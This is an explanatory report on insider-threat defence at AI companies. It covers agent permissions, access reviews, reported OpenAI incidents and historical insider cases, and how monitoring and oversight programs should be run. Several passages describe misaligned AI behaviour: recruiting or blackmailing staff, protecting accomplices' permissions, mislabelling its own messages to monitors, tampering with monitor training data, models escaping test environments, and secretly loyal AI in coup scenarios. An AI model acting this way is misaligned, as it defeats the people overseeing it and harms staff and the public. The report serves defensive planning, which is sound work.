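### Permissions that employees give to AI agents

Employees increasingly let AI agents use their accounts to read files, change code or send messages. A review of an employee's access should also cover what their agents can access. Otherwise, an engineer could lose the right to change the monitoring system while their agent kept a working key to it.

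This could undo the whole benefit of reducing access in the 400-person example. If each of the remaining 40 people has an agent that can change the monitoring, and all the agents run on the same misaligned model, that model could change the monitoring without recruiting anyone.

*CreepScope* (2026) measured how much unneeded access agents held during 12 workflows. It counted one unit for each unneeded permission an agent held during one step.

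| How the agent received permissions | Average units of unneeded access | Units left over after the last use | Unneeded permissions at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything from the start | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Only what the task required, from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Each permission when needed, with no removal | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |

Granting permissions more carefully removed most of the excess, but it did not change the amount left over after a permission's last use. To eliminate that part, the company has to revoke each permission as soon as the agent has finished with it.

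An agent can also change after an employee authorizes it, for example when its developer replaces the underlying model. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) calls the resulting problem authorization drift. The paper defines the problem formally but does not measure how often it occurs. It proposes a fixed ceiling on the permissions an agent can be given, with the acknowledged drawback that a high ceiling gives little protection and a low one interrupts useful work. An AI company could at least make an agent's permissions expire whenever its model changes. Employees would find this annoying, since models change often, but a new model may have goals that the old one did not.

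The employee's own approval is weak evidence that an agent needs a permission. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the check under time pressure. The paper concludes that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not by itself count as a wish to allow the same thing in future. If an owner justifies an agent's access by pointing to 200 earlier approvals, those approvals may only reflect habit.

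### The charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan

The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room, drew attention to how much an employee can learn using the company's own tools. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Alfozan had joined the company in July 2025. Federal agents arrested him on October 9, and he has pleaded not guilty.

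Prosecutors allege that Alfozan asked a workplace tool which rooms the company's leaders and outside partners used for meetings. According to NDTV, a court filing says he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which summarizes a Fortune article, says investigators also reported access to a folder titled "Saudi Gov Docs".

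No court has yet decided whether any of this is true. The Los Angeles Times reported that no footage shows Alfozan installing the recorder, because the room had no camera at the time. Other cameras showed him nearby, and prosecutors say a camera installed later recorded him checking behind the television. OpenAI's investigation recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

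At a later bail hearing, prosecutors said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) reports that, according to a filing, many of these involved "what may be trade secrets" and he was often in touch with people affiliated with the Saudi government while making them.

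The indictment nevertheless charges him only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The week before the hearing, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. At the hearing, a prosecutor said the defendant had trade-secret material on his computer. This doesn't contradict the earlier statement, because he could have had the material without stealing it. The judge said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," and ordered his release on bail.

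Mint reported that Alfozan's first lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that the charge concerned only a recording law. In a later filing, the defense denied that he had any "special or covert ties" to the Saudi government. After the hearing, another defense lawyer predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory". The trial is set for January 20, but the defense plans to ask for a delay.

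An access review might not have prevented the alleged bugging, and a better lock would have been more useful. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter it, so he may have had no permission to revoke.

The alleged searches are more relevant. If Alfozan was entitled to read the documents that the AI tool found, reviewers should have asked why an engineer needed to know about executives' travel. If he wasn't, the tool gave him more than his own permissions allowed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of this second problem, in which an internal AI with broad access shows restricted information to someone not authorized to see it. A company can reduce the risk by limiting the tool's searches to what the user can already open.

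### Complaints about open access at OpenAI

Overly broad permissions become more dangerous when employees have an AI tool, even one that respects those permissions, because it can find things they would never have come across. Some OpenAI staff had complained about broad access since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose report NDTV published, that employees took their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

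Employees had wide access to code because OpenAI stored most of it in a single repository, including details of sensitive projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search through it. Staff also worried about research documents on GitHub and Slack.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights or all of its code. OpenAI and one of the five people said the company has restricted access to sensitive work. The complaints come from anonymous sources, so outsiders can't easily judge how wide access is today.

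Two intrusions show why the complaints matter. In 2023, a hacker took details about GPT-4, and OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, an ordinary employee's access was enough to get those details. In July 2026, according to the security firm Hacktron AI, three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. A recruited employee could have reached those systems without breaking in.

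OpenAI has since put more effort into the problem. In August, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve security infrastructure, one of the sources said. In *The Defender's Window*, co-founder Greg Brockman writes that OpenAI uses its own models to find accounts with too many privileges, and warns that AI makes "forgotten permissions" easier to exploit.

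AI that recommends which permissions to remove could make access reviews much faster, but it would also influence who keeps access. If it were misaligned, it could protect its accomplices' permissions or recommend removing those of the people most likely to stop it. People should therefore make the final decision about access to model weights, monitoring, training data and releases, using a list of permissions that comes directly from those systems rather than from the AI.

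### When managers approve everything unread

Access reviews usually fail because managers approve every line without reading it. A manager with 12 staff who each hold 60 permissions has 720 lines to review. Just checking what each line allows would take more than 17 hours at the speed people achieved with the Windows tool. Clicking "approve" draws no complaints and takes an hour at five seconds a line.

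*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) analyzes the same failure in a system where AI agents draft changes to data-sharing rules and people approve them. If people approve whatever arrives, an attacker who can write the drafts can in effect make the rules. The paper proposes simple software that flags any change that adds a permission or weakens a restriction. Two people must approve each flagged change, and each approver may handle only a limited number in a given period. Flagged changes over that limit wait in a queue whose length everyone can see. Changes to the flagging software are handled the same way.

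An AI company could adapt most of this to its access reviews. Permissions that nobody has used for 90 days could expire automatically, which would leave a much shorter list. Owners would then have to write a reason for each permission still on it. The security team could also add a few false entries, such as a permission for someone who left the company last year, and see which owners notice.

Staff who wait days in a queue for access will share passwords or ask a colleague to do the task, and the company's records will then attribute the work to the wrong person. An emergency route can reduce this pressure if it grants access immediately, alerts the security team and ends the access within hours.

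### The cost to research

Research at AI companies depends on people combining ideas from different projects, so restricting who can read what may slow it down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little burden from the first two of their five security levels and noticeable constraints at the third. The top two would probably change how the whole organization works. The fifth bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive areas, a restriction they call particularly challenging for AI research.

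Competition makes companies reluctant to accept such burdens. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Companies do sometimes accept a large burden after an incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that its new controls add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Those burdens came from measures such as monitoring and isolating models, so they don't indicate how burdensome access reviews would be.

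Restricting edit access should slow research much less than restricting read access. Many of the 360 people who lost access to the monitoring system in the earlier example might only need to look at its settings, and the company could let them keep doing so. Read-only access would do little to prevent leaks, and settings that reveal the monitor's weaknesses should stay restricted. But it would stop a recruited employee from switching the monitor off, while barely disrupting everyone else's work.

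## Where insider-threat programs have failed

Vetting missed Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes, nobody rotated John Connolly away from his gangster informant, and guards at a New York prison skipped searches that might have exposed an escape. Bunn and Sagan's 2014 guide for nuclear security managers collects many more such failures and gives ten lessons, each about a mistake to avoid. Nuclear sites rarely share their own incidents, so the guide also draws on cases from intelligence agencies, armies, bodyguards and banks.

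| Mistake | An example from the guide |
| --- | --- |
| Assuming it can't happen here | Two of Indira Gandhi's own guards killed her |
| Expecting background checks to solve the problem | A trusted employee of many years stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992 |
| Assuming that someone will act on obvious warnings | An officer defended Osama bin Laden in front of colleagues for years before he shot soldiers at Fort Hood |
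| Ruling out conspiracies | A group of insiders tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian weapons plant in 1998 |
| Relying on a single safeguard | Researchers beat all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they studied, in about five minutes each on average |
| Neglecting security culture and unhappy staff | Guards at a US uranium store ignored alarms while an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters walked in |
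| Forgetting that insiders know the defenses | The spy Robert Hanssen searched the FBI's database for his own name |
| Assuming that people follow the rules | Managers told guards about mock attacks in advance |
| Looking only for malice | A scientist probably mailed anthrax to draw attention to the danger of anthrax |
| Preparing only to prevent harm, not to limit it | Japanese regulators talked a prefecture out of basing a nuclear drill on an earthquake, a year before Fukushima |

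### Trusting people who have been loyal

In June 1984 the Indian government sent troops against Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi then received death threats, and officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer edge of her compound. She refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. On October 31, two Sikh guards killed her. Beant Singh, the senior of the two, was her favorite. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) describes him as a loyal guard until weeks before the killing.

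The weak point in Indira Gandhi's security was how the guards closest to her were chosen. The officer in charge of her security said after her assassination that he and his colleagues had planned for an attack from outside. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders shouldn't overrule their security staff for purely personal or political reasons. But the plan Gandhi rejected was crude, because it judged guards by their religion, as a ban on foreign engineers would judge staff by nationality. Drawing each shift's guards at random would have separated most conspirators without singling anyone out.

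The guide also cites a database, published by RAND in 1990, in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. This is a good reason to watch the guards, but it doesn't show that they were more likely to steal than other employees, because that depends on what share of the staff were guards. If 41% were, guards stole at the same rate as everyone else, but if only 10% were, each guard was about six times as likely to steal as another employee.

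At an AI company, security engineers and the staff who monitor models have a role like that of Gandhi's bodyguards. An AI that tried to recruit them would benefit from their trust, as Beant Singh benefited from Gandhi's. In what psychologists call the halo effect, people who like someone for one reason tend to assume that the person has other good qualities. An engineer may trust an assistant just because it has fixed their code every day for a year.

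An employee's loyalty can also disappear before a review detects the change. Ilyass Boughalab passed a security check in 2009 and had access to a vital area of a Belgian nuclear plant. According to Bunn and Sagan (2018), his later radicalization took only months, and in late 2012 he left to fight for terrorists in Syria. They also cite a German analysis of people who went abroad to fight, which found that many had become radicalized in less than a year and 13% showed no signs until they turned up in Syria. Nobody knows whether an AI could change a person's loyalties this quickly, but it would have far more hours of conversation in which to try.

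### Threats that reach both keyholders

The vault of the Northern Bank in Belfast opened only if two managers worked together. In December 2004, thieves dressed as police officers went to two managers' homes and took their families hostage. The managers then helped them steal £26 million. The thieves allegedly had links to the Provisional Irish Republican Army.

Prosecutors later charged one of the managers, Chris Ward, with taking part willingly and claimed that the kidnapping of his family was a sham. Ward denied it, and a court acquitted him in 2008.

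The two-person rule failed here because the gang threatened both managers at once. Better vetting would not have helped either, since honest people also protect their families. Such coercion seems to be common in large robberies. *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, by Camp and Williams, describes a study of 23 attempted and successful heists in which coerced staff were the most common kind of inside help.

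The robbers had to know in advance whom to threaten. If the bank had chosen its two keyholders at random from ten managers after the robbers had seized two managers' families, the chance of choosing those same two managers would have been 1 in 45. The robbers could have seized all ten families, but a crime that large is much harder to keep secret overnight.

An AI can't hold a family hostage by itself, although it might hire people who would. It could more easily threaten to reveal secrets it had found in company email, and threatening two people would take hardly more effort than threatening one. It could also bluff with a fake recording of a child's voice, which might make a parent approve something before checking that the child was safe.

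A company could give staff a duress signal, such as a second password that appears to approve an action but freezes it and alerts the security team. The signal would have to work outside any system the AI can see. Ward's prosecution suggests also telling staff beforehand how the company will treat someone who acts under threat. An employee who expects to become a suspect has one more reason to obey the blackmailer and say nothing.

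### Warnings that nobody put together

On November 5, 2009, Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot soldiers who were preparing to leave Fort Hood in Texas for Afghanistan. He killed 13 people and wounded 29. For years, Hasan had justified suicide bombing in front of colleagues and supervisors. An FBI-led counterterrorism team in San Diego had obtained emails between him and a foreign terrorist, whom the press identified as Anwar al-Awlaki.

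Bunn and Sagan, drawing on research by the political scientist Amy Zegart, explain why nobody stopped Major Nidal Hasan before the 2009 Fort Hood shooting, even though many people had seen warning signs. The Army kept two sets of files on each officer. The local base kept the detailed file and destroyed it when the officer moved on. The other file consisted of yes-or-no answers and an overall rating, and all of Hasan's reports were positive even though he did his job very badly.

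The San Diego team wanted an investigation, but the Washington team had jurisdiction and considered the case less urgent. Each team believed the other was watching Hasan's later emails. The Washington team checked only the positive reports and did not interview Hasan or anyone who worked with him. A junior official decided the emails were part of a research project.

Hasan's colleagues also had reasons to stay silent. Removing an officer took a long time and a lot of paperwork, and the Army wanted to keep its psychiatrists. Some officers worried that disciplining a Muslim for political statements would look like discrimination. Hasan was also about to transfer to Fort Hood, so colleagues at his old hospital would soon no longer have to deal with him, even if they did nothing.

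It is not unusual for coworkers to stay silent about warning signs. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He called coworkers "infidels" and warned members of his union to look out if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported it, although the rules required them to. Authorities in Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

The excuse that the emails were research would be even more convincing at an AI company, where people who test models for dangerous behavior routinely have strange conversations with them, some involving plans to escape. A colleague who saw one of these conversations on a screen would assume it was a test, and would nearly always be right. If testers registered each experiment before starting it, the security team could more easily tell planned conversations from unplanned ones.

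The company would also have to avoid misleadingly positive reports like Hasan's. As with handovers between reviewers, investigators should work from the original conversations, because the AI that summarizes an employee's record may have recruited that employee.

Better information sharing helps only if there is information to share, as there was with Hasan, who announced his beliefs for years. An employee deceived by an AI might have nothing of the kind to reveal.

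### The scientist nobody suspended

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people contracted anthrax, and five died. Investigators eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the Army's research institute for infectious diseases, who had played a large part in developing an anthrax vaccine.

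Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. Bunn and Sagan write that the "best available evidence" points to him. But a National Research Council committee concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax in the letters came from.

Whether or not Ivins sent the letters, the institute missed many warnings about him. Bunn and Sagan (2018) list several. Therapists found him highly dangerous, but nobody reviewed their records. He complained about his own paranoia, and nobody reported it. Subordinates reported that he behaved bizarrely and that they were afraid of him, but nobody acted. Ivins had been eccentric for so long that the people around him no longer noticed when his behavior became worrying.

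This list comes partly from hindsight. Investigators examined Ivins's life closely because they suspected him, and the same effort might have uncovered alarming facts about scientists who had no part in the attacks. Even so, his subordinates' fear was a good reason to limit his access to anthrax while someone looked into it.

Suspending a leading specialist can stop the work that depends on them, which gives managers a reason to explain away warnings about that person. The Army's need for psychiatrists similarly helped protect Hasan. AI companies compete hard for a small number of top researchers, so a manager might tolerate secretive work habits or an intense attachment to a model that they would question in a new employee. An AI that understood this would have reason to approach a top researcher first.

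Bunn and Sagan doubt that the sender of the anthrax letters wanted to kill anyone, since Ivins could have caused far more deaths if he had tried. They think he mainly hoped to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, which would also have helped his career and his income from vaccine patents. They mention a milder case at the Ignalina nuclear plant, where Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control system to show that security needed improving.

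An AI safety researcher could similarly reason that if governments are ignoring the danger of AI, a small and supposedly controlled escape might frighten them into acting before a large one happens. A misaligned AI would only need to encourage someone who already half believed this argument. Questions about loyalty would not identify such a researcher, because they would sincerely want to protect the public.

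### Logs that Google searched too late

Linwei Ding's theft from Google succeeded despite a fairly serious security program. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google logged file transfers, compared badge records with logins to catch employees who seemed to be in two places at once, and limited network access for staff traveling in China. It also restricted the secret documents to people whose work involved them, including Ding.

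Starting in May 2022, Ding copied text from confidential files into the Notes application on his company laptop. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. According to the indictment, he had uploaded more than 1,000 files by May 2023. He spent about five months of that year in China, where he met investors for a startup that had offered to make him chief technology officer.

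Google's response in December 2023 went as follows:

- December 2: Ding uploaded more files while in China, and this time Google detected it.
- December 8: He told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the company's information.
- December 14: He booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.
- December 26: He resigned.
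- December 29: Google learned that he had presented himself at a conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads.

Google seems to have had the evidence it needed on December 8, but it took another three weeks to find the older uploads. The delay probably mattered. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer after he had signed the statement, less than two weeks before he resigned.

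At Ding's request, a colleague also scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days in December, which made it look as if Ding were there. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the colleague as an intern. Software that compares badges with logins can't work if people lend each other their badges.

It is less clear how well Google restricted the documents. Ding's lawyers argued that many of them were open to a wide range of employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury still convicted him. Even a strict access review would probably have let him keep his permissions, because he needed them for his job. For the same reason, Google's Facade software would have had little to flag.

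Google took about 19 months to discover Ding's first upload, and it is not clear that the theft was sophisticated. In an August 2026 ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At sentencing in September, the same judge called it "systematic" and "brazen".

An accomplice with an AI's help might be harder to catch. An internal model with information about which transfers the company inspected could suggest a trick like using the Notes application on the first day, and write a convincing explanation for the investigator. A company can prepare by requiring a full search of past activity after any confirmed violation, however good the excuse.

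Ding's punishment may not deter many people. He received one day short of a year in prison, and NDTV Profit reports that he must also pay more than $189,000. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

### Warnings that reached the top at OpenAI

At Fort Hood, the warnings never reached anyone who had all the relevant information. At OpenAI, two employees emailed top executives directly to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures.

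Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and other targets. OpenAI first disclosed its models' role on July 21, 2026, as Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) noted in a letter to the company's chief executive.

Reporters saw some of the messages, but the account of what followed comes from employees who did not have permission to speak. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognizes "a need to move faster".

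Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack. In September, OpenAI revealed that its latest model had broken through new safeguards and reached the internet. But when the company reviewed its records, it found other unauthorized internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. Closer monitoring could have caught some of those cases earlier and given the company a reason to slow down before the models attacked anyone.

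Outsiders who reported flaws had similar trouble. After Hacktron's researchers broke into OpenAI's systems, OpenAI's head of information security wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and the company paid them $6,500. Another researcher, Patrick Wardle, said his team's report got no results until he contacted friends at OpenAI and the head of information security directly. Junior employees would get little use from a reporting channel that works mainly for people with friends at the company.

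Nobody has suggested that an AI recruited anyone in this case. But a report that a model had asked an engineer to keep a secret would go to the same executives, with the same release date approaching. Dismissing such reports would also make recruitment easier, because employees whose own warnings have failed might be the most willing to listen to an AI. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, the AI looked for a sympathetic researcher after the company's leaders had dismissed its concerns.

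The company eventually responded to its researchers. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models, then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its researchers had raised. By then the attacks were public, so it is hard to know whether those concerns would have been enough on their own.

### Did the reforms work?

Most of these failures led to new rules. In 2010, a Pentagon review of the Fort Hood shooting recommended that commanders share more information about troubled personnel with each other and with the FBI. After the anthrax letters, the federal government tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens. Since 2013, laboratories have had to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access to the most dangerous pathogens, and to keep assessing staff who have access.

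There is little evidence about how much harm these reforms prevented. It is discouraging that Dickerhoof and colleagues found records missing almost ten years after Fort Hood, although their study did not test the reforms.

President Obama's 2011 order on insider threats did not prevent another huge leak. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a systems administrator working under contract for the National Security Agency, leaked a vast number of secret files. According to the 2018 work by Bunn and Sagan, one of his tasks was to look for security weaknesses. He arranged a transfer to a site in Hawaii that had not yet installed software to detect unusual activity, and copied the files with simple tools. We therefore can't tell from his case whether the software would have caught him, but the case does show the danger of protecting sites one at a time. An AI with access to a company's security plans could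 likewise look for the team due to be protected last.

Serious cases are also too rare to show whether a reform works. If an organization suffers one every 20 years on average and a reform halves that rate, the chance of a decade without a case rises only from about 61% to 78%. A decade without one is likely either way, so managers could easily credit a useless reform or abandon a good one.

Companies could measure events that happen more often than betrayals to learn sooner whether a program has fixed the weakness that the last case exposed. Google could measure how long it takes to search an employee's history after a violation, and OpenAI could track how many internal warnings lead to a change and how quickly. These figures would not prove that a program stops betrayals.

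### What the public record leaves out

Lessons from famous failures are biased, because failures tend to become public and successes rarely do. Suppose one program faces 100 attempts and stops 90, while another faces ten and stops none. Each has ten failures, so an outsider who counts only failures would think the two programs equally bad.

The same bias can make a useful measure look worthless. If 90% of organizations check their employees' backgrounds, and the checks halve the risk of betrayal, about 82% of betrayals will still happen at organizations that run checks. Most of the insiders in a collection of cases would then have passed a background check.

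The record is especially thin for nuclear sites. Camp and Williams, in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, used the most thorough collection of public cases they could find, which contained only seven. Money motivated five of them, and staff lacked strong habits of reporting concerns in all seven. These cases don't show that better reporting would have prevented the thefts. A site where someone reported a thief early might never have appeared in the collection, and nobody knows how many sites with equally poor reporting had no thefts.

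Some cases remain unsolved even when the damage is public. In 2014 an insider drained the lubricant from a turbine at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor, causing about $200 million of damage, but investigators never identified the person. Other cases stay secret because they are classified or because a company fears for its reputation. AI companies depend on investors and customers, so they too have a reputational reason to keep quiet.

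The largest gap in the record is that nearly every recruiter was human. Blake Lemoine took up an AI's cause, but nothing suggests that the AI had planned it. The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise pressured a stranger, who refused. Lessons about organizations probably carry over to AI recruiters better than lessons about motives. Logs that nobody searches and executives with deadlines are problems whether the recruiter is a human or an AI. The finding that most thieves wanted money may be much less relevant.

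With so few real cases, AI companies will have to rely partly on staged ones, such as supervised exercises in which a model tries to recruit staff. These can also fail, as mock attacks did at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee. Guards employed by the contractor Wackenhut regularly earned top scores for repelling the attacks, and the company received $2.2 million in bonuses. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general found that managers had been cheating for years. Bunn and Sagan write that managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target and how many attackers there would be. Some guards reportedly also disabled the sensors that recorded when a laser hit them, so the system could not count them as shot. An AI company that stages a recruitment attempt should hide the date from anyone whose bonus depends on the result.

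## Who runs the program, who audits it and what it costs staff

At Y-12, managers undermined the tests of their own guards. An AI company could have a similar problem if its executives control the insider-threat team. Those executives want the next model released on time, and one of them might be the suspect.

### The central team

Thiergart and colleagues based the insider-threat part of their draft standard on PM-12, an entry in the US government's general catalog of security controls. PM-12 is one sentence requiring an organization to run an insider-threat program with an incident team from several disciplines. In its notes on PM-12, the government puts a senior official in charge and has the team combine technical records, such as logins, with nontechnical ones. It singles out personnel files because lasting discontent and conflicts with coworkers often precede some kinds of insider crime.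 It also warns that using these files raises serious privacy concerns, so lawyers should help decide what the team may monitor.

The draft's version for AI companies draws the team from security, legal and human resources staff. The team monitors people in more sensitive jobs more closely. Staff at the lowest two of the five levels get periodic criminal checks and account audits, while the team intensively monitors how custodians of model weights use the most restricted systems. At the third level, staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and at the fourth they must also give notice of travel.

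The control doesn't specify who may suspend an employee's access, how the employee can contest the decision or who the team reports to. It leaves the thresholds for action to a separate document. A company could let any team member on duty suspend a dangerous permission for two days, since an accomplice might need only hours to do serious damage. A longer suspension could require the agreement of the senior official and a lawyer, and the company should give the employee its reasons and a chance to reply.

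In the earlier vetting example, a test of 5,000 staff wrongly flagged about 250 people. Sending each of them home for two days would lose 500 working days, or roughly two years of one person's work. Suspending only the permission in question, such as the right to change monitoring settings, would let most of them keep working.

The team also shouldn't have free use of everything the company knows about its staff. These are possible limits for an AI company:

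| Record | Why the team might want it | A sensible limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access logs and file transfers | They show what someone did | The team can search them at any time |
| Conversations with the company's AI | They may contain the recruitment itself | Search the AI's messages first, and read the employee's only in a specific case |
| Personnel files | They may explain a grievance | Human resources answers specific questions and keeps the file |
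| Health records | Illness or stress may explain odd behavior | Leave them out unless the employee offers them |
| Whistleblower complaints | They identify unhappy staff | Leave them out entirely |

### When an executive is the accomplice

A team that reports to the chief executive can't easily investigate the chief executive. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that the leaders of AI companies are among the people most likely to use advanced AI to seize control of a country. In one of its scenarios, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive, which no other human needs to know about. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until the armed forces deploy military systems with the same loyalty.

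A human plans that plot, but the AI could also have a plan of its own. Forethought considers a leader who attempts a coup with AI systems that only pretend to obey. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems seized power themselves. The leader would then have been their unwitting accomplice. At first the two plots might look the same to a security team, because both could begin with an executive asking for unlogged access to a model without its usual safeguards.

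Forethought recommends security that holds against even the most senior insiders. Different human teams would control different stages of a model's development, even after AI could do all the work, and several people would review all the code. Insiders could use models without safeguards only through a system that logs every use, or with permission from several people.

The company could also compute a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and store copies of the code in several safe places. An executive who controlled only one of those places could not hide a later change to the weights. But the fingerprint would not reveal a secret loyalty that somebody had trained into the model before the company computed the code.

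Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could abolish many of the safeguards. But no executive can remove government oversight alone, and a leader would find it hard to explain abolishing an established rule that imposes little burden. A leader might also never consider seizing power without a clear opportunity.

The head of an insider-threat program could report to the chief executive on ordinary cases and to an independent committee of the board on any case that involves an executive. The committee would have to approve any decision to dismiss the head or cut the program's budget. It would also need its own lawyer and a copy of the access logs that no executive could edit.

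A board is still an imperfect check. Chief executives often help choose directors, and directors depend on management for most of their information. If management's AI writes the board's briefings, a misaligned model could influence the committee as well as the executive. Alerts about executives would be harder to suppress if a regulator or an outside auditor received them at the same time as the committee.

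### When an AI helps to investigate itself

AI companies already use AI to monitor the AI agents their staff work with, and they are expanding this monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending it to most of the company's internal use of frontier agents. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

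Having people read every conversation would be impractical. The 5,000 staff in the earlier example would have 250,000 conversations a day with AI. At one minute each, reading them all would take about 520 people working eight-hour days.

The model that sorts the conversations may be the one trying to recruit staff, or a closely related model. It could mark its own messages as harmless, or write a summary that makes the employee who reported it look unstable. In tests by Lynch and colleagues, one Claude model often answered wrongly about another AI's behavior when a truthful answer would have helped train that behavior away.

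A model could also attack the monitoring itself. Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on its Mythos Preview model lists tampering with a later stage of the monitoring among the attacks that could do great damage before anyone responded. It adds that the data used to train monitors usually gets a less strict review than other training data. A model that helped produce such data could therefore weaken future monitors without recruiting anyone. Anthropic still judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, partly because it had found essentially no sign that the model was inclined to do this.

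Even an outside audit might miss a hidden loyalty if it relies on AI systems that share that loyalty. Forethought warns that, for this reason, a company far ahead of its rivals could not reliably use its own AI systems to audit itself. If several companies have similarly capable models, their systems can check one another.

Several safeguards follow:

- The suspected model, and others from the same developer, take no part in the investigation.
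- Any report that an AI behaved suspiciously goes directly to a person.
- An AI may raise an alarm, but only a person may dismiss a serious one or suspend somebody's access.
- The company regularly inserts conversations that contain a known recruitment attempt, and measures how many the AI flags.
- The models don't learn how the monitoring works. According to Anthropic, most of its agents have no information about this, and they are generally bad at guessing.

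Having people check a sample of the AI's decisions is useful but easy to overrate. Suppose the AI dismisses 900 reports, including five real ones it is concealing. If people recheck a random 10% of the dismissed reports, they have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of finding at least one of the five. Rechecking half would raise the chance to 97% but remove much of the benefit of using AI. Reports about an AI should therefore skip the AI's sorting completely.

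The guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* calls for companies to report what share of known bad behavior their AI monitors catch and how often those monitors raise false alarms. If AI runs part of a security control, the company should also assess whether that AI is capable and trustworthy enough for the job.

### Whistleblowers

An insider-threat team looks for employees who are unhappy with the organization and might pass information to outsiders, a description that also fits many whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a longtime supporter of whistleblowers, objected that the US federal program could become a way to crack down on them. In 2014 the FBI came to the Senate to explain how its own program would avoid targeting whistleblowers, but its representatives walked out after about ten minutes.

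President Obama's 2011 order bars insider-threat programs from deterring legally protected disclosures. But the same team looks for both leakers and spies, so an employee deciding whether to speak up has to trust that the people reading the logs will recognize a protected disclosure.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person in the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. Officers and directors receive regular summaries of these reports, but the company does not have to tell someone accused of wrongdoing about the accusation, which is useful if the suspected accomplice is an executive.

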